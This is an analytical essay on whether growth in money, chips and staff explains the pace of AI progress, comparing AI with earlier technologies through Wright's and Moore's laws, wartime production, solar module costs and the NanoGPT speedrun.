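# Does industry growth alone explain the pace of AI progress? AI compared with earlier technologies

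## The question and the measures it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved every year since about 2010, while the industry that builds them has grown enormously. An AI model is a computer program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the program on large amounts of text, images and other data. During training, software adjusts the numbers after each error to make the next guess a little better. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

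Many older technologies, including aircraft, solar panels and computer chips, improved for decades as their industries grew. Engineers made small improvements, the products got better or cheaper, more people bought them, and the sales paid for more engineers. AI may be another case of this, with its speed explained entirely by how much companies now spend on it. Testing that idea requires stating it precisely and carefully defining a few measures.

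### Two claims

"AI is improving like any other technology" can mean two things. The pattern claim is that AI improves as earlier technologies did, through many small engineering changes that many people make and that accumulate over time. The sufficiency claim is that growth in the industry's inputs, such as money, chips and staff, is enough on its own to explain how fast AI is improving.

Either claim can hold without the other. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the falling cost of reaching a given level of AI performance largely to the accumulation of incremental changes, and less to breakthroughs. If that is right, and if AI systems now find a growing share of those small changes, the process would still look like ordinary engineering from outside, so the pattern claim would hold. But the amount of money and the number of chips and engineers would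 no longer explain how fast the changes arrive.

In the opposite case, nearly all progress would come from two or three big inventions, each of which yields larger gains when a company uses more computing power. After those inventions, companies would only have to keep buying chips. Growth in inputs would explain the pace of progress well, even though the process would be unlike the gradual refinement of an aircraft engine.

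Industry growth can itself lead to better methods, because companies pay researchers to look for them and pay for the computing power to test them. Better methods therefore count against the claim that growth alone explains the pace of AI progress only if they arrive faster than the increase in researchers and experiments can account for.

A current dispute is about how much of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research came from AI itself and how much from additional computing power. METR, an outside evaluator with high-level access to the company, examined how far AI is speeding up that research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reads METR as estimating that AI itself caused 80% of the past year's speed-up. He does not dispute the speed-up, but he objects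 that a company whose researchers became more productive would also have good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. After accounting for that extra computing power, he calculates that AI's share drops below 50%.

### The inputs and how fast they grow

Money is the easiest input to see. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion in August 2026. You and Bye add that growth may be slowing within 2026, since the combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took around four months to double again. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic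 spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The largest cloud companies, which rent out much of this capacity, expected to make nearly $700 billion in AI capital investments in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

Revenue is a result of progress as well as a cause of it. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power makes better AI. Inputs and capabilities would therefore rise together whichever was driving the other, so the fact that both have risen sharply is weak evidence that industry growth alone explains the pace of progress.

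Much of the money goes to chips. In *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates, the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. In 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, it grew by a factor of roughly 6. Chip performance per dollar has also improved by about 49% a year since 2023.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020. The cost of training rises 3.5 times a year, and chips improve by 49%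 a year, which together give growth of 5.2 times a year. The estimates therefore agree reasonably well, although they cover slightly different years, and they imply that training compute grows mostly because spending does. Chip sales grow 2.5 times a year, so training compute can keep growing 5 times a year only if training runs use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

Research compute is the computing power that companies use for experiments to test new methods, rather than for the final training run that produces a released model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs make up only a small share of spending on research and development computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Companies seldom publish this split, so the growth of research compute is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier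 labs* proposes that the public should be able to track it. For now, two other figures give partial evidence. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that the computing power required doubled each year among those that took significant resources to develop.

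Headcount grows more slowly than most of these measures. According to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026), OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 during 2026. The hiring accompanied a push to sell to businesses, so the number of researchers may well have grown by less.

Data, the last of the inputs, has grown about 2.5 times a year by volume, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts. Developers also filter their data and increasingly generate it with other models, which no simple growth rate captures.

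### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Two companies with the same chips and budget can produce quite different models because one has better methods or data. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet does better on a range of tests. The name is a bit misleading, since better data also raises algorithmic efficiency.

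Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of the reference date, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount the older methods would have needed to get the same result.

Suppose that in one year training compute grows fourfold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add up, so we can compare them by counting doublings. Fourfold growth is 2 doublings, threefold growth is about 1.58, and twelvefold growth is the total, about 3.58. Compute therefore contributed 2 / 3.58, or about 56%, of the growth, and efficiency contributed the other 44%.

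Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation but split compute growth into better hardware, at a factor of 1.5 a year, and larger investment, at a factor of 2.5. Multiplying these by a factor of 3 for more efficient algorithms gives 11.25 a year. By the same count of doublings, investment supplies about 38% of the total, hardware 17% and algorithms 45%. This version is useful for the sufficiency claim because it separates the compute companies gain by spending more from what they gain because chips improved.

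These percentages are rough, partly because the efficiency figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency multiplies by 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. If compute still grows 4 times a year, the share from compute falls from 67% at the low end of that interval to 26% at the high end. Counting in doublings also makes sense only if each doubling of effective compute brings a similar step in capability. The evidence for that comes from scaling laws, the empirical finding that performance tends to improve by a predictable amount when developers multiply training compute by ten. Bengio and colleagues caution that such regularities may not hold beyond the range researchers have observed.

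A subtler problem is that the multiplication uses the same efficiency gain for small and large training runs. For some methods, called scale-dependent innovations, the gain grows with training compute. When a company that already has such a method builds a bigger model, measured efficiency rises even though nobody has invented anything, and a gain that came from the bigger budget is counted as the result of better methods.

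Effective compute also leaves out inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question. This omission mattered little in 2020, but it matters a good deal for reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024 and work through many intermediate steps before answering.

### The pace that needs explaining

AI capability is hard to measure over time because any single test is too hard for models at first and too easy a few years later. A capability index combines many tests into one score so that models from different years can be compared on the same scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for instance, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

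A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 the best models had a time horizon on software tasks of about two and a half hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. Those values are now out of date, but the gap between them shows why a time horizon needs to be reported with its success rate.

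Steady progress can correctly be described as exponential or linear, depending on the measure. Time horizons doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025, which is exponential growth. The ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, which is linear growth, while effective compute multiplies.

The linear trend in ECI scores has also become steeper. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has climbed by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Meanwhile, growth in chip sales slowed. In February 2026 Epoch AI also noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This makes it harder to explain the pace by training compute alone, but it is less of a problem for the sufficiency claim as a whole, since spending on research compute and inference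 compute was rising over the same period.

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, and the hardest can take a top mathematician days. When it came out in 2024, the best models scored under 2%; GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached about 25%, Bengio and colleagues report. A percentage score is a poor basis for a growth rate, though, because it cannot go above 100, and what benchmarks measure is open to doubt. Models have also moved from set problems to open ones. The AI results of 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. They also include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups, written for the proof checker Lean.

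### Four views

The accumulated-engineering view is that AI improves as aircraft and chips did, through small gains that a growing industry pays for, and that this growth is enough to explain the pace. The computing-power view is that larger training runs and more chips account for nearly all the progress, and that new methods matter mainly because they let companies make use of that scale. The methods-and-data view is that new techniques and better training data are the main causes of progress, and that computing power is necessary but does not set the pace. The self-acceleration view is that AI systems now do enough of the research on their successors to make progress faster than the industry's money, chips and staff would otherwise allow.

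## How earlier technologies improved as their industries grew

The accumulated-engineering view draws on the history of other industries, whose products got cheaper and better while output grew. Engineers and economists have measured this relationship since the 1930s and largely agree on its shape, but it is harder to establish whether growth causes the improvement.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

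Theodore Wright, who later headed US aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed an early formula in *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936). He conjectured that the cost of building a given model of airplane at a given plant falls as a power of the number built:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is the total number built so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how steeply costs fall. Economists call this relationship Wright's law, the learning curve or the experience curve. It implies that every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same percentage.

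On a 20% learning curve, each doubling of total output multiplies the cost by 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first airplane costs $1 million, the second costs $800,000, the fourth $640,000 and the eighth $512,000. These three doublings nearly halve the cost, and another three nearly halve it again, to about $262,000, but the plant has to build 56 more airplanes to get there. At a steady eight airplanes a month, the first three doublings take one month, the next three take seven months, and the three after that take 56 months. To keep costs falling at the same yearly rate, the plant must keep raising its monthly output.

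The obvious explanation is that people learn on the job. Workers and managers improve the manufacturing process as they go, and psychologists have found a similar curve in the time people need for tasks such as rolling cigars (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). Wright's law describes many products besides airplanes. The cost of Ford's Model T followed it quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

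Moore's law ties improvement to time instead. In its original form it concerns the number of transistors, or tiny electronic switches, that manufacturers fit on a computer chip. That number doubled every year at first and later every two years, according to *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*. Researchers now use the name for any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

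cost = B × e^(−mt)

t is the time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the rate of decline. The formula has no term for output, money or staff, so if it were exactly true, costs would fall at the same rate whatever the industry did. It fits many technologies reasonably well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to 53 technologies, treating each cost as a steady downward trend with random shocks added. The trends differed between technologies, but the forecast errors followed a common statistical pattern.

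### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar power, aluminum and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's output and inflation-adjusted unit cost. For each technology, they picked a past year, fitted the formulas to the data before it, and compared the forecasts with what later happened.

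Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. A formula based on yearly output, which represents the savings from large-scale production, did worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues conclude that experience matters in addition to scale, though the yearly-output formula did well enough to suggest that scale does matter. A formula combining Wright's law with Moore's law fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

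Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as those between formulas. The forecasts were also fairly rough. For example, data up to 2009 gave an expected 2020 cost for home solar power of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range from 3 to 12 cents.

The two laws also tend to make similar errors. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), when one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

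Devendra Sahal showed in 1979 that Moore's law and Wright's law describe the same curve when cumulative output grows at a steady exponential rate. If output equals A × e^(gt), where g is its growth rate, then t = ln(output / A) / g. Substituting this into Moore's law, in which cost is proportional to e^(−mt), gives a cost proportional to output^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with b = m/g.

A product that starts at $100 shows how this works. Its cumulative output doubles every three years, and it has a 20% learning curve.

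| Year | Cumulative output | Cost under Wright's law (20% less per doubling) | Cost under Moore's law (7.2% less per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | 2,000 | $80 | $80 |
| 6 | 4,000 | $64 | $64 |
| 9 | 8,000 | $51 | $51 |

From these figures alone, no one could tell whether the cost fell because the industry made more or because time passed. Nagy and colleagues found that real industries usually present the same problem, because cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case they studied. The b they measured for each technology closely matched m/g, the value Sahal's formula predicts.

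The same algebra applies to anything else that grows exponentially. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, which covers 28 areas of technology, confirms Sahal's equation for patents and revenue as well as output. A smooth curve of improvement against revenue is therefore no stronger evidence of causation than a smooth curve of improvement against output.

There is a further problem, which is that lower prices attract buyers. Lafond and colleagues set out a simple model by the economist William Nordhaus in which cost falls for two reasons: experience, with strength b, and progress from outside the industry, at a yearly rate a. (This a is different from the constant in Wright's formula.) Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and it also responds to price with a strength ε, the price elasticity. The slope of the learning curve that a researcher would measure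 is then

measured slope = −(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

Suppose experience has no effect on cost (b = 0), outside progress cuts costs by 5% a year, and demand grows by 10% a year on its own, plus another 1% for each 1% fall in price. Output then grows at 15% a year while cost falls at 5%, so the measured slope is −5/15, or about −0.33. This corresponds to a 20% learning curve, even though experience has no effect on cost.

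### Evidence from wartime production

Separating the causes requires a case in which output changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues use US military production during the Second World War. Defense spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces chose what to buy based on battlefield needs. Price was among the official criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the criteria were speed of delivery and good use of existing factories and machinery.

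Output also rose sharply, leveled off and then fell instead of continuing to grow exponentially, which made it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armored car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car continued to fall more or less steadily. If the savings had come only from a high rate of production, the labor per car should have risen when production fell.

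The researchers assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with each product's own experience and how much with a general trend over time. The trend represents progress that would have occurred regardless of the product's own output, such as through ideas from other industries. The percentages for each doubling below are calculated from their estimates.

| What Lafond and colleagues measured | Coverage | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of total fall from the general trend |
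|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | Branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

When they left out the general trend and applied a standard method to the labor data, they found a fall of 20% per doubling, the same as Wright's figure. The estimate was lower when they allowed for the trend, as one would expect if ordinary learning curves include progress from elsewhere in the effect of experience. They concluded overall that experience and outside progress mattered about equally, and the published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports the same.

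The even split is an average, and some of the evidence for it is weaker than the rest. The labor results barely changed under different statistical methods, but in the contract data the effect of experience disappeared once each branch could have its own trend. The results also depend on estimates of how much of each product companies had made before the war. Under assumptions the researchers consider plausible, the general trend's share never rose above about 70%.

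Lafond and colleagues also use "experience" to mean more than learning on the job. They had no monthly figures on research for individual products, so any research that grew along with production counts as experience. Earlier work on Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that US yards mass-produced during the war, found that additional machinery explained most of the gain in labor productivity. A study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, but Lafond and colleagues did not find the same pattern across their much larger sample.

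I think the safest reading is that a surge in demand can lower costs, but that much of the improvement would have happened anyway. This is evidence against both Moore's law taken literally and the idea that an industry's own growth explains everything. However, wartime factories mostly produced fixed designs in large numbers, so they are a weaker guide to industries that keep redesigning their products.

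### What made solar modules cheaper

Solar power is closer to that situation, because companies changed both the product and the way they made it. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that the cost of solar panels, or modules, fell from about $29 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

Researchers wrote an equation for what a solar module costs to make, rather than fitting a curve to output and cost, and used it to calculate how much each change had contributed to the fall in cost. The rise in module efficiency from 8% to about 15% accounted for 23% of the fall. Cheaper materials other than silicon contributed 21%, cheaper silicon 16% and using less silicon 14%. Larger silicon wafers and larger factories contributed 11% each, and fewer defects 7%.

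No single invention dominates that list. In MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*, Jessika Trancik, a co-author of the study, says that having many different "knobs" to turn helps keep costs falling steadily. When engineers run out of ways to save silicon, they can still make larger wafers or build a bigger factory. This supports the pattern claim well, at least for solar power.

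Kavlak and colleagues then grouped these changes by the kind of activity behind them. Public and private research and development accounted for 59% of the fall in cost. Economies of scale accounted for 22%, and learning by doing, which they define narrowly as small improvements from routine production, for 7%. The remaining 12% or so came from other sources, mainly cheaper silicon thanks to the computer chip industry.

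Scale became more important relative to research over time. A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012. The study's abstract describes scale as "approaching" research in importance after 2001, while MIT News calls it the largest factor in the later years. The paper's own figures add up to about 47% for scale and 43% for research between 2001 and 2012, which narrowly supports MIT News.

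These shares differ from the wartime study's estimate of about half mostly because the two studies define experience differently. The wartime study counts any research that grows with production as experience, whereas the solar study counts research separately. It would be better to compare everything that a growing market paid for with everything else.

Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the solar market, such as subsidies and guaranteed prices, were responsible for about 60% of the cost reduction. They get this figure by adding the contributions of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that private companies contributed that half. If private research had no effect, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be roughly a third. They also estimate that up to 23% of the cost reduction came from developments outside the solar industry. Growth mattered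 a great deal, but mostly because it paid for research and larger factories. Public research and other industries accounted for much of the rest of the cost reduction.

These results depend on how the researchers assigned each change to a cause. For example, they classed larger wafers and savings in silicon as research, although routine production may have contributed to both. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method leaves out chance meetings of people and events without which solar power would probably still be expensive. An equation can show that higher efficiency lowered the cost, but not whether someone else would have made the same improvement if those people had never met.

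### More researchers for the same rate of progress

If much of the improvement comes from research, it matters how much research each step takes. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined Moore's law and found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Their reasoning starts from a simple equation:

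rate of improvement = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of improvement per unit of research effort. A doubling every two years is a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. If the number of researchers rises 18-fold and chips keep improving at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. If productivity had stayed constant, chips would have improved 18 times as fast.

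In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the typical earnings of college-educated men. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, so it also reflects spending on equipment and materials. By this measure, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year from 1971 to 2014, halving about every ten years.

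That figure depends on how much of the companies' research is counted, since many of them also worked on other products. Different adjustments for this give a fall in research productivity by a factor of between 8 and 26. The estimate would be too high if the researchers had missed companies that were important in the 1970s and later disappeared, so they took care to include early firms such as Fairchild. Help from other fields is less of a concern, because a materials science discovery that improved chips would make chip research look more productive and the decline look smaller.

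Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen beyond chips as well, by about 5% a year for crop yields and by a factor of 41 since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole.

The word "harder" in the title *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is open to dispute. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, points out that some 25 doublings since the early 1970s would make chips about 32 million times as dense. The latest doubling therefore adds far more transistors than an early one did, so it is not so surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection changes how we should describe the result, but many chipmakers treated doubling density on schedule as a target, and to meet it they still had to keep expanding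 their research.

A steady trend can therefore hide a large change in the effort needed to sustain it. The number of transistors on a chip grew about as fast in 2010 as in 1975, but by 2010 that growth took much more research.

### What to expect from an industry that grows as fast as AI

Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when an industry's growth rate changes. Nagy and colleagues note that if solar production suddenly began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate as before. Their data contained too few such cases to tell which law is right. The wartime evidence favors something in between, where part of the improvement depends on growth and part continues regardless.

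Epoch AI estimates that AI chip sales, measured in computing power, grow 2.5-fold a year. If the cumulative total grows equally fast, it doubles about 1.3 times a year. A 20% learning curve would then lower costs by about 26% a year, compared with about 7% for a product whose cumulative output doubles every three years. The wartime estimates, which allow for outside progress, imply that growth itself would lower costs by only 5% to 18% a year.

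Based on this history, we would expect the AI industry's rapid growth alone to make AI improve unusually fast. But a 26% yearly fall is much smaller than the two-thirds yearly fall in required training compute implied by a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The comparison is loose because a learning curve tracks the cost of a fixed product, while AI companies keep replacing theirs. It is also unclear how to measure AI's cumulative output, since one could count chips, models trained or questions answered, and each grows at a different rate.

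New technologies can also improve faster than a long-run average suggests. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) observes that first versions tend to be poor and that rapid progress often follows, probably because many easy improvements remain. For example, the highest available intensity of artificial light doubled about every 10 years from 1800 to 1945, but about every six months for over 15 years after the invention of the laser. Korzekwa calls these patterns impressions that he has not tested rigorously, and he names Moore's law as a counterexample, since computer hardware improved smoothly through several changes of underlying technology.

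Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in the chip industry may have fallen so quickly because research effort grew so quickly, and researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. Chip research grew by about 7% a year, far more slowly than most of AI's inputs are growing now. If AI follows the same pattern, its research productivity should be falling quickly even while its models improve at a steady pace. That pace should drop when the money, chips and staff stop growing so fast.

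## The view that AI is improving by ordinary accumulated engineering

Several writers think AI is improving as aircraft, solar panels and chips did, through many small changes that a growing industry pays for. But their claims differ, and some write more about how slowly people will adopt AI than about how fast it improves.

### What supporters of the view argue

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and possibly superintelligent, not to suggest that AI is unimportant.

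Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of methods, the development of products and the spread of those products through society, and hold that each has its own timescale. In slides about their paper, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as an example of a product. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind the technology in fields where mistakes are dangerous, because organizations and regulators change slowly. They also consider benchmarks a poor guide to economic value, because scores measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of products.

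Most of this concerns adoption. Hospitals could take 20 years to change how they work while the models improved severalfold every year. Slow adoption would affect the pace of research only indirectly, by limiting the revenue that AI companies can spend on chips and staff. That limit has not been tight so far, given how fast OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor have also questioned particular claims about what AI can do, such as Google's report that AI agents had written an operating system. Google had not released the full prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied existing programs. This is a good reason to be cautious about one demonstration, but it does not show how fast methods are improving.

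In *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, traces AI's core ideas back through the statistical methods of the 1990s and the neural networks of the 1940s to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. It attributes AI's recent success to internet data, greater processing power and cheap cloud computing rather than any fundamental breakthrough, and concludes that strict new regulation is unwarranted.

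However, the age of the ideas does little to explain the pace of progress, because researchers had neural networks for decades before AI began to improve quickly. If data and processing power caused the faster improvement, ITIF's account fits the computing-power view at least as well as the accumulated-engineering view.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more general argument in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He reads a large body of research as showing that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small innovations, and he saw little reason to expect AI to be different. He was asking whether one AI team could suddenly leap far ahead of the others, which would be more likely if progress were "lumpy", meaning that it came in a few large pieces.

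Many small, independent improvements also produce a smooth trend. If engineers make 100 improvements to a product in a year, and each makes it 1% better, the product becomes about 2.7 times as good. If ten of them fail, it still becomes about 2.4 times as good. If a single invention had to supply the whole gain, the product would improve 2.7-fold in the year the invention arrived and hardly at all in other years. Hanson likewise writes in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation*, also on Overcoming Bias, that the rare big innovations move the overall curve only a little.

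Hanson expects AI to fit this pattern because he thinks intelligence is a collection of many tools, most of them useful for fairly specific purposes. He described this view in an interview with the research group AI Impacts. If he is right, there is no master algorithm to discover, and developers have to improve the tools one by one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. But OpenAI also used far more computing power for GPT-4, so his remark does not establish how much the little things contributed.

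### Counting the changes in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it possible to count such changes. Contestants train a small language model as fast as they can, on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, until it reaches a loss of 3.28 on a sample of web text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to Jordan's *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code and record table, the target matches a reproduction of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

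The first entry took 45 minutes in May 2024. The machine and the target stay the same, so any later reduction in time has to come from better methods or better code. The table below divides the progress since then into four stages. The figures for the last three come from the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026). Shares are measured in doublings of speed, as with effective compute.

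| Stage | Training time | Speedup | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 improvements | 45 minutes to 176 seconds | 15-fold | 45% |
| Next 70 improvements | 181 to 68 seconds | 2.7-fold | 16% |
| One entry combining several changes | 68 to 40 seconds | 1.7-fold | 9% |
| Brunborg's text hints | 40 to 6.7 seconds | 6-fold | 30% |

The second stage starts at 181 seconds because the organizers changed how they timed the runs and updated the software. Until late 2026, the contest illustrated accumulated engineering well. The first 20 improvements cut the time by an average of about 13% each and the next 70 by about 1.4% each. These included a faster way for chips to exchange results (0.8%), a newer version of the PyTorch software (2.4%) and removing one of the model's layers (0.5%).

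METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, contributed by 36 people, which together made training 31 times as fast by March 2026. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known technique, account for a factor of about 21, leaving a factor of only about 1.5 for deeper ideas. When METR sorted the changes by origin, it found that techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup.

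However, a small gain in the contest can matter much more elsewhere. METR considers Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, a breakthrough. Developers later used it to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

The contest's speed also exaggerates the pace of invention, because early contestants mostly adopted methods that others had already developed. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gains over the seven years since GPT-2 and finds that the compute needed to train such a model fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Changes to the model's design contributed most. Running the same calculations faster contributed only about 10% over the life of the contest, though many entries took this approach.

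A factor of 1.6 a year is well below the threefold gain that Genewein and colleagues assume for AI as a whole. Part of the gap arises because the contest holds the training data constant. When *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* adds a rough estimate for better data and better use of it, the rate rises to about 2.2. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen faster. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the code behind the contest's first entry, estimates that it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a 600-fold drop, or about 2.5-fold a year, but a good part of it comes from cheaper chips.

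### Whether a few large changes outweigh the many small ones

In October 2026 Brunborg cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, mainly by using the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the AI chips did the training. He used them to build a table of what usually follows each short sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) in 37 billion tokens of web text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help greatly with passages that appear only a few times, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, but most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases.

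Brunborg calculates that this cut the time by a larger percentage than all the other records since January 2025 combined. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because small changes produced nearly all of the progress for almost two years, and then a single idea produced 30% of the total to date.

Supporters can answer that the idea followed smaller ones. Earlier contestants had already given the model tables based on pairs of words, which cut the time by 5%, and then larger tables for longer sequences. Brunborg also had to write fast code to make his table practical. In their view, a big invention is often the last in a series of smaller ones. This fairly describes how the idea came about, but the gain still arrived almost all at once.

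It is also unclear how far either kind of evidence applies to frontier models. Brunborg's table covers much more text than his small model sees in training. A frontier model trains on far more text and can memorize more of it, so the hints might help it less.

The small changes have the same problem. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that none of the contest's improvements clearly becomes more valuable as models grow, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says that some are unlikely to work at larger scale. In experiments with larger amounts of training compute, two innovations accounted for most of the measured efficiency gains. A contest with a small model and a fixed budget could not have revealed changes of that kind, so its long list of minor improvements is weak evidence that minor improvements dominate at the frontier.

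The contest also does not test whether growing inputs are enough to explain the pace. The records list successful changes but leave out failed attempts, hours of work and computing power spent on experiments. Without those figures, no one can tell whether progress grew faster than the effort, more slowly or at the same rate.

### Technological momentum

Some supporters of the accumulated-engineering view emphasize the surrounding industry more than individual improvements. The historian Thomas Hughes developed this idea in *Networks of Power* (1983), his study of how electric power systems grew. Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) explains that he counted banks, factories and power companies as parts of the system, along with machines. He argued that social pressures and limits shaped its development, as did the technical possibilities.

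Power companies had a strong reason to expand. A generating plant costs money even when idle, so it pays to serve customers who need electricity at different times. A plant that supplies only lighting, for example, must be large enough for the evening peak but might run at a quarter of its capacity on average. If the company also signs up factories that use the same total amount during the day, it doubles its sales without building anything and halves the plant's cost per unit of electricity. *Momentum*, a text on the concept, uses this need for varied demand to explain the growth of huge generating plants and continent-wide grids.

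A system that grows in this way also gathers engineers with specialized skills, lenders who expect repayment and customers who depend on it. They all have reasons to keep it going in the same direction. Hughes called this technological momentum.

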